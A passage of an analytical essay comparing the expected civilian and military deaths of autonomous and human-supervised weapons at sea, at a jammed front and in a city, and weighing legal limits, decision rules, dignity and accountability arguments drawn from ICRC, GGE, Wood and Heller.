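| Expected deaths with the weapon switched off | 4,500 | 190 | 5 |

With these inputs, the autonomous weapon does less harm on the ship and at the front, and the supervised one does less harm in the city. But in the city, using either weapon does far more harm than leaving it switched off. When 99 of 100 people in the street are civilians, even the supervised weapon kills more than five civilians for every fighter.

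The last row also shows what happens if removing the supervisor lets an army examine more objects. Each extra 1,000 objects the autonomous weapon examines reduces expected deaths by 4,250 on the ship and by about 105 at the front, but increases them by about 89 in the city.

### What reverses each result

On the ship, even a supervisor who caught every false alarm would not reverse the result, because this would save only 25 lives, far fewer than the number who would die because of the delay. The result would reverse only if the delay caused fewer than one missile in 500 to get through, which is unlikely in a large attack. Suppose eight missiles appear at the same moment 24 kilometres away and fly at 300 metres a second, so that they arrive in 80 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds for each missile would approve the last shot just as the missiles hit.

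The result reverses, and the supervised ship does less harm, if fewer than about 14% of the approaching objects are missiles. This is because supervision does less harm when the ratio of false alarms to correct detections exceeds one to six. The Patriots in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine missiles, a ratio slightly above one to six, even after whatever checks the crews made. But if a wrongful strike kills an average of 1.5 people, as it did then, instead of ten, supervision does less harm only when the ratio exceeds about one to one.

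The risk of escalation can also reverse this result. Supervision does less harm if a wrongful strike causes more than about 570 deaths on average, which it would if it had a 1 in 1,800 chance of starting a war that kills a million people. The added risk is probably much smaller for a ship already at war, but nobody can rule out a risk that large for a ship on patrol in a peacetime crisis, when most of the aircraft it sees will also be harmless. The same ship might therefore reasonably use its automatic mode during an attack and require human approval at other times.

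At the front, the result depends on the share of vehicles that are lawful targets and on how many deaths result when a vehicle escapes. Supervision does less harm if fewer than 78% of the vehicles are lawful targets, or if escaped vehicles lead to fewer than about one death for every 27 that escape. An artillery piece would probably lead to more deaths than that, but an idle supply truck might not.

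Changing one input at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. If 85% of the vehicles are lawful targets and an escaped vehicle leads to 0.1 deaths, the supervised weapon does less harm than the autonomous one (77 deaths against 86), but neither change alone would produce this result.

Jamming causes nearly all of the supervised weapon's disadvantage at the front. If the drones used fibre-optic cables and never lost their links, the totals would be 86 deaths with a supervisor and 85 without. An army that can protect its links, or let a drone continue to a target the supervisor has approved, would lose much less by keeping the supervisor.

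In the city, an escaped fighter would have to kill about 45 people for the autonomous weapon to do less harm than the supervised one. The result could reverse more easily if engineers relied on the supervisor and let the machine raise twice as many false alarms. The supervised weapon would then do more harm if the supervisor caught fewer than about half of them.

The city's base rate also depends on how the army looks for targets. If intelligence narrows the search until half of the people examined are fighters, expected deaths are 244 with a supervisor, 250 with the weapon switched off and 266 without a supervisor. But if each escaped fighter goes on to kill more than about 0.86 people, the autonomous weapon does the least harm, because the supervisor wrongly rejects a fifth of the fighters the machine has found. The case for supervision in cities is therefore stronger when the weapon searches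 a crowd than when good intelligence has already identified most of the people the weapon examines.

### Limits on area, time and target type

A commander can limit an autonomous weapon without having a person supervise every engagement, by fixing the area, duration, type of target and number of attacks in advance and keeping a way to recall the weapon. The draft text by the GGE on LAWS lists all four limits among the measures states should take. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) goes further and would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. It also calls for a person to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off or, where that is not feasible, for a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself.

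Existing treaties contain similar rules. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and attacks a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

Each limit reduces a different part of expected harm:

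| Limit | What it reduces | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The number of non-targets within reach | Targets outside escape, and false navigation signals may lead the weapon out of the area |
| Duration | The chance that civilians arrive after the commander's decision | Targets that appear later escape |
| Target type | False alarms, and targets whose status may change | Other lawful targets escape |
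| Number of attacks | Harm from shared faults, and automatic replies in an exchange of fire | Someone must renew the permission or send more weapons |
| Recall or self-destruction | The time a fault can go on causing harm | Recall needs a working link |

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles, which remain military whatever happens between the commander's decision and the attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon with an old target description could attack the bus after it had stopped being a lawful target. Earlier drafts from the expert group included the restriction to military objectives by nature, but the draft report of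 July 2026 did not, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

The restriction could let many lawful targets escape on a front like Ukraine's, where both armies have used civilian vehicles for supplies and assaults. It also does nothing against an enemy who makes a civilian vehicle look like a tank.

The formula treats limits like a supervisor who makes all the decisions beforehand. They prevent a share of the false alarms and exclude a share of the lawful targets, and jamming does not affect them. The shares below are assumed, and the calculation treats the supervisor's decisions as independent of the limits.

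| Expected deaths per 1,000 objects or people | Ship | Jammed front | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms prevented by the limits | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Lawful targets excluded by the limits | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Fully autonomous within limits | 273 | 95 | 23 |
| Human-supervised within the same limits | 694 | 164 | 12 |

At the front, the limits cut wrongful strikes from 6.3 to 1.3 and raise total deaths only from 85 to 95. The autonomous weapon with limits does less harm than the supervised one without them, unless the limits exclude more than about 72% of the lawful targets. In the city, the autonomous weapon with limits also does less harm than a supervised weapon without them. A fair comparison gives both weapons the same limits, since an army can impose them on either, and supervision then still nearly halves the harm.

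None of these city totals is below the five deaths expected with the weapon switched off. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) describes a stricter limit for wars in which fighters look like civilians. The weapon would hold fire until someone used a weapon against the people it was protecting. Software could look for such attacks directly, without working out who belongs to which group.

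Suppose that rule prevents 99% of the false alarms but also excludes 80% of the fighters. Using the autonomous weapon then does less harm than leaving it off if each fighter it kills would otherwise have killed more than about 1.2 people. That is plausible for someone already shooting at a crowd. But no published test shows that a machine can apply the rule this reliably, and a police officer or a shopkeeper defending his shop may also be pointing a gun.

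### Three rules for uncertain inputs

The simplest rule is to choose whichever form of targeting has the lower expected harm on the best available estimates. This rule uses all the evidence and favors neither form by default. But the estimates may be little more than guesses, and people who want a particular weapon can often supply them.

Under another rule, an army would reject any arrangement whose worst plausible case exceeds a cap, then choose the one with the lowest expected harm among the rest. The cap could be the harm that would normally occur with no weapon, which is 4,500 deaths for the ship, 190 for the front and 5 for the city.

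Suppose a column of evacuees arrives at the front, so that half of the vehicles are civilian, and the shared defect makes the weapons misjudge half of the civilian vehicles. Expected deaths are 785 for the unrestricted autonomous weapon and 172 for the supervised one. If a commander allows the autonomous weapon only 20 attacks before someone checks the results, wrongful strikes kill at most 60 people, and the total is 160 even if every lawful target then escapes. The autonomous weapon therefore passes only with this limit.

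On the ship, both arrangements stay below the cap. The shared defect would raise the autonomous total to 725, while an overwhelmed crew that let half of the detected missiles through would raise the supervised total to about 2,380. Human supervision has the worse bad case here, so a cap on the worst case does not automatically favour it.

Under the last rule, anyone who wants to remove the human supervisor must first provide good evidence that the autonomous weapon does less harm in the conditions where the army will use it. For the ship, a navy could run exercises to show that crews fall behind during large attacks, and use the automatic mode only when most of the approaching objects are clearly missiles.

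At the front, the army would have to show the share of vehicles that are lawful targets, the system's false-alarm rate, and how many people die because a vehicle escapes before it could remove the human supervisor. It could estimate the share of lawful targets by counting vehicles from the air. If that share were 85% and an escaped vehicle led to 0.1 deaths, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 10%. Testers could show this with 95% confidence by running about 30 independent trials on non-targets without a mistake, as long as the enemy did not come up with a new trick. It would be much harder to show how many deaths result from an escaped vehicle.

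| Rule | Ship under attack | Jammed front | City crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous | No attack |
| Cap on the worst case | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous within limits | No attack |
| Burden of proof | Fully autonomous, if exercises confirm the delay | Human-supervised | Human-supervised |

The rules differ most at the front, where each leads to a different choice. They also differ in the city, because the burden-of-proof rule covers only whether to remove the human supervisor. An army could follow that rule and still carry out supervised attacks that do more harm than holding fire, so it needs a separate rule about whether to attack at all.

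If the central estimates for the front are right, keeping the supervisor while waiting for proof also does harm, causing 74 additional deaths for every 1,000 vehicles. The argument for keeping the supervisor anyway is that removing the person may be difficult to undo once an army has dismissed its operators and designed its weapons without communication links. That argument is weaker for a ship whose crew can change modes with a switch.

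Any proof should be based on outcomes, and CNA wants states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. It cites an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars. The self-driving cars were never at fault, but they crashed more because they followed the rules of the road without anticipating bad human drivers. The study is weak evidence about today's cars, but a weapon could likewise follow its instructions perfectly and still kill more civilians than a soldier would. CNA also suggests starting with easier missions and learning from them before moving to harder ones. It adds that if autonomous weapons did prove to make fewer mistakes, using them might count as one of the precautions that the law of war requires.

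### When the target is a person

Some objections depend only partly on these totals, or not at all. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if an army limits where and for how long they operate. Much of its argument is still about harm. A person can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and the ICRC believes the signs of this depend so much on context that it would be extremely hard to build a machine that recognises them. It also fears that governments would use such weapons for policing, or that criminals and terrorists would acquire them.

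The history of landmines gives this argument some support. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996. A large majority then decided that the restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by people, and in 1997 banned those mines but not mines designed for vehicles. A simple ban can be easier to enforce than a limit that depends on each commander's estimate of a base rate. But it would also rule out the rare cases in which an autonomous weapon would save lives, such as Wood's weapon that attacks only people who are shooting.

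The ICRC's rules give nearly the same results as the cap on the worst case. They would allow the ship's defence against missiles, allow attacks on tanks at an empty front within limits, and forbid the drones in the city. The main difference is that they would forbid autonomous attacks on people even where such attacks were expected to cause less harm than supervised ones.

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by a British disarmament group, also argues for a ban on targeting people but stresses that such a ban would not be enough. As the city's numbers show, a weapon that looks only for vehicles can still kill a family in a car. Stop Killer Robots complained after the November conference in Geneva that the outcome delays any ban on targeting people, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

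### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the decision to kill. On this view, a human should make that decision afresh each time, even if the machine is more accurate. Lower false-alarm rates cannot answer this objection, because it concerns how the decision to kill is made rather than the number of people killed.

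Heller replies that people make this decision when they write the targeting rules, and that the objection rests on an outdated picture of war, in which soldiers kill face to face and think hard about each death. An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider the people there one by one either.

This reply shows that autonomous weapons are less unusual than their critics suggest, but it doesn't fully answer Heyns's objection. A person who writes a rule about men with rifles has not considered whether to kill a particular man, and someone who thinks each target is owed that consideration may object to much artillery fire as well. Some supervised targeting fails the same standard. An analyst who approves a strike after spending 20 seconds checking only that the target is male has given little thought to the target's life.

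People who accept the principle can treat it as a constraint and use the numbers to see how much harm following it would add. In the city crowd, it adds none, because the supervised weapon does less harm than the autonomous one, and holding fire does even less. On the ship, the principle hardly applies, because the targets are missiles. It adds the most harm at the front, if it extends to soldiers inside vehicles.

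### Responsibility

Critics also worry that nobody will answer for a wrongful attack if a machine chose the target. Wood argues that a weapon only carries out a process, so the people who chose to use it must be responsible for any breach of the law. The ICRC also holds that commanders remain accountable, and concludes that they must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. It thinks they can do so only under strict limits.

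Wood illustrates the argument with an enemy headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians work, including cleaners and secretaries. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone would recognise uniforms but sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol, and would be expected to kill three to five civilians. The numbers are invented. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, since in both cases the commander is attacking the headquarters and expects some civilians to die. Because the drone would kill fewer, the law would normally require the commander to use it.

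The example is a good argument against banning a weapon merely because it sometimes attacks civilians by mistake. But it compares the drone with a bomb, not with the same drone under human supervision. If an operator with a video link could tell a mop from a rifle, the duty to minimise civilian harm would favour keeping the operator, unless jamming or delay made that impractical.

Wood also assumes that the drone in the example kills every soldier in the building, but acknowledges elsewhere in the article that a weapon guaranteed to kill all enemy soldiers would be unlawful, because it would leave them no chance to surrender. The drone would therefore have to recognise surrender or stop before it attacked people it had already wounded. Wood thinks machines can recognise clear gestures such as raised hands, and notes that some South Korean sentry weapons reportedly do so already. This ability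 would not protect a soldier who is unconscious and cannot make a gesture.

Tracing every attack to a commander settles who is responsible in principle, but a court would still need to know what the commander could have foreseen. Limits on the weapon's use also make this easier to judge. A court could more easily decide what was foreseeable for an officer who allowed attacks on tanks along one road for two hours than for one who released a weapon over a city for a week. Heller considers the problem of missing accountability greatly overstated and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in this respect.

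Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make it easier for democracies to go to war, by reducing deaths among their own soldiers and among civilians. The totals above leave out this harm because they compare attacks within a war that is already under way. With the central estimates for the front, autonomy would save 7,400 lives over 100,000 vehicles. One additional war that killed 10,000 people would outweigh that. Heller points out that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect. The objection therefore applies to many other weapons too, but that does not reduce the deaths an additional war would cause.
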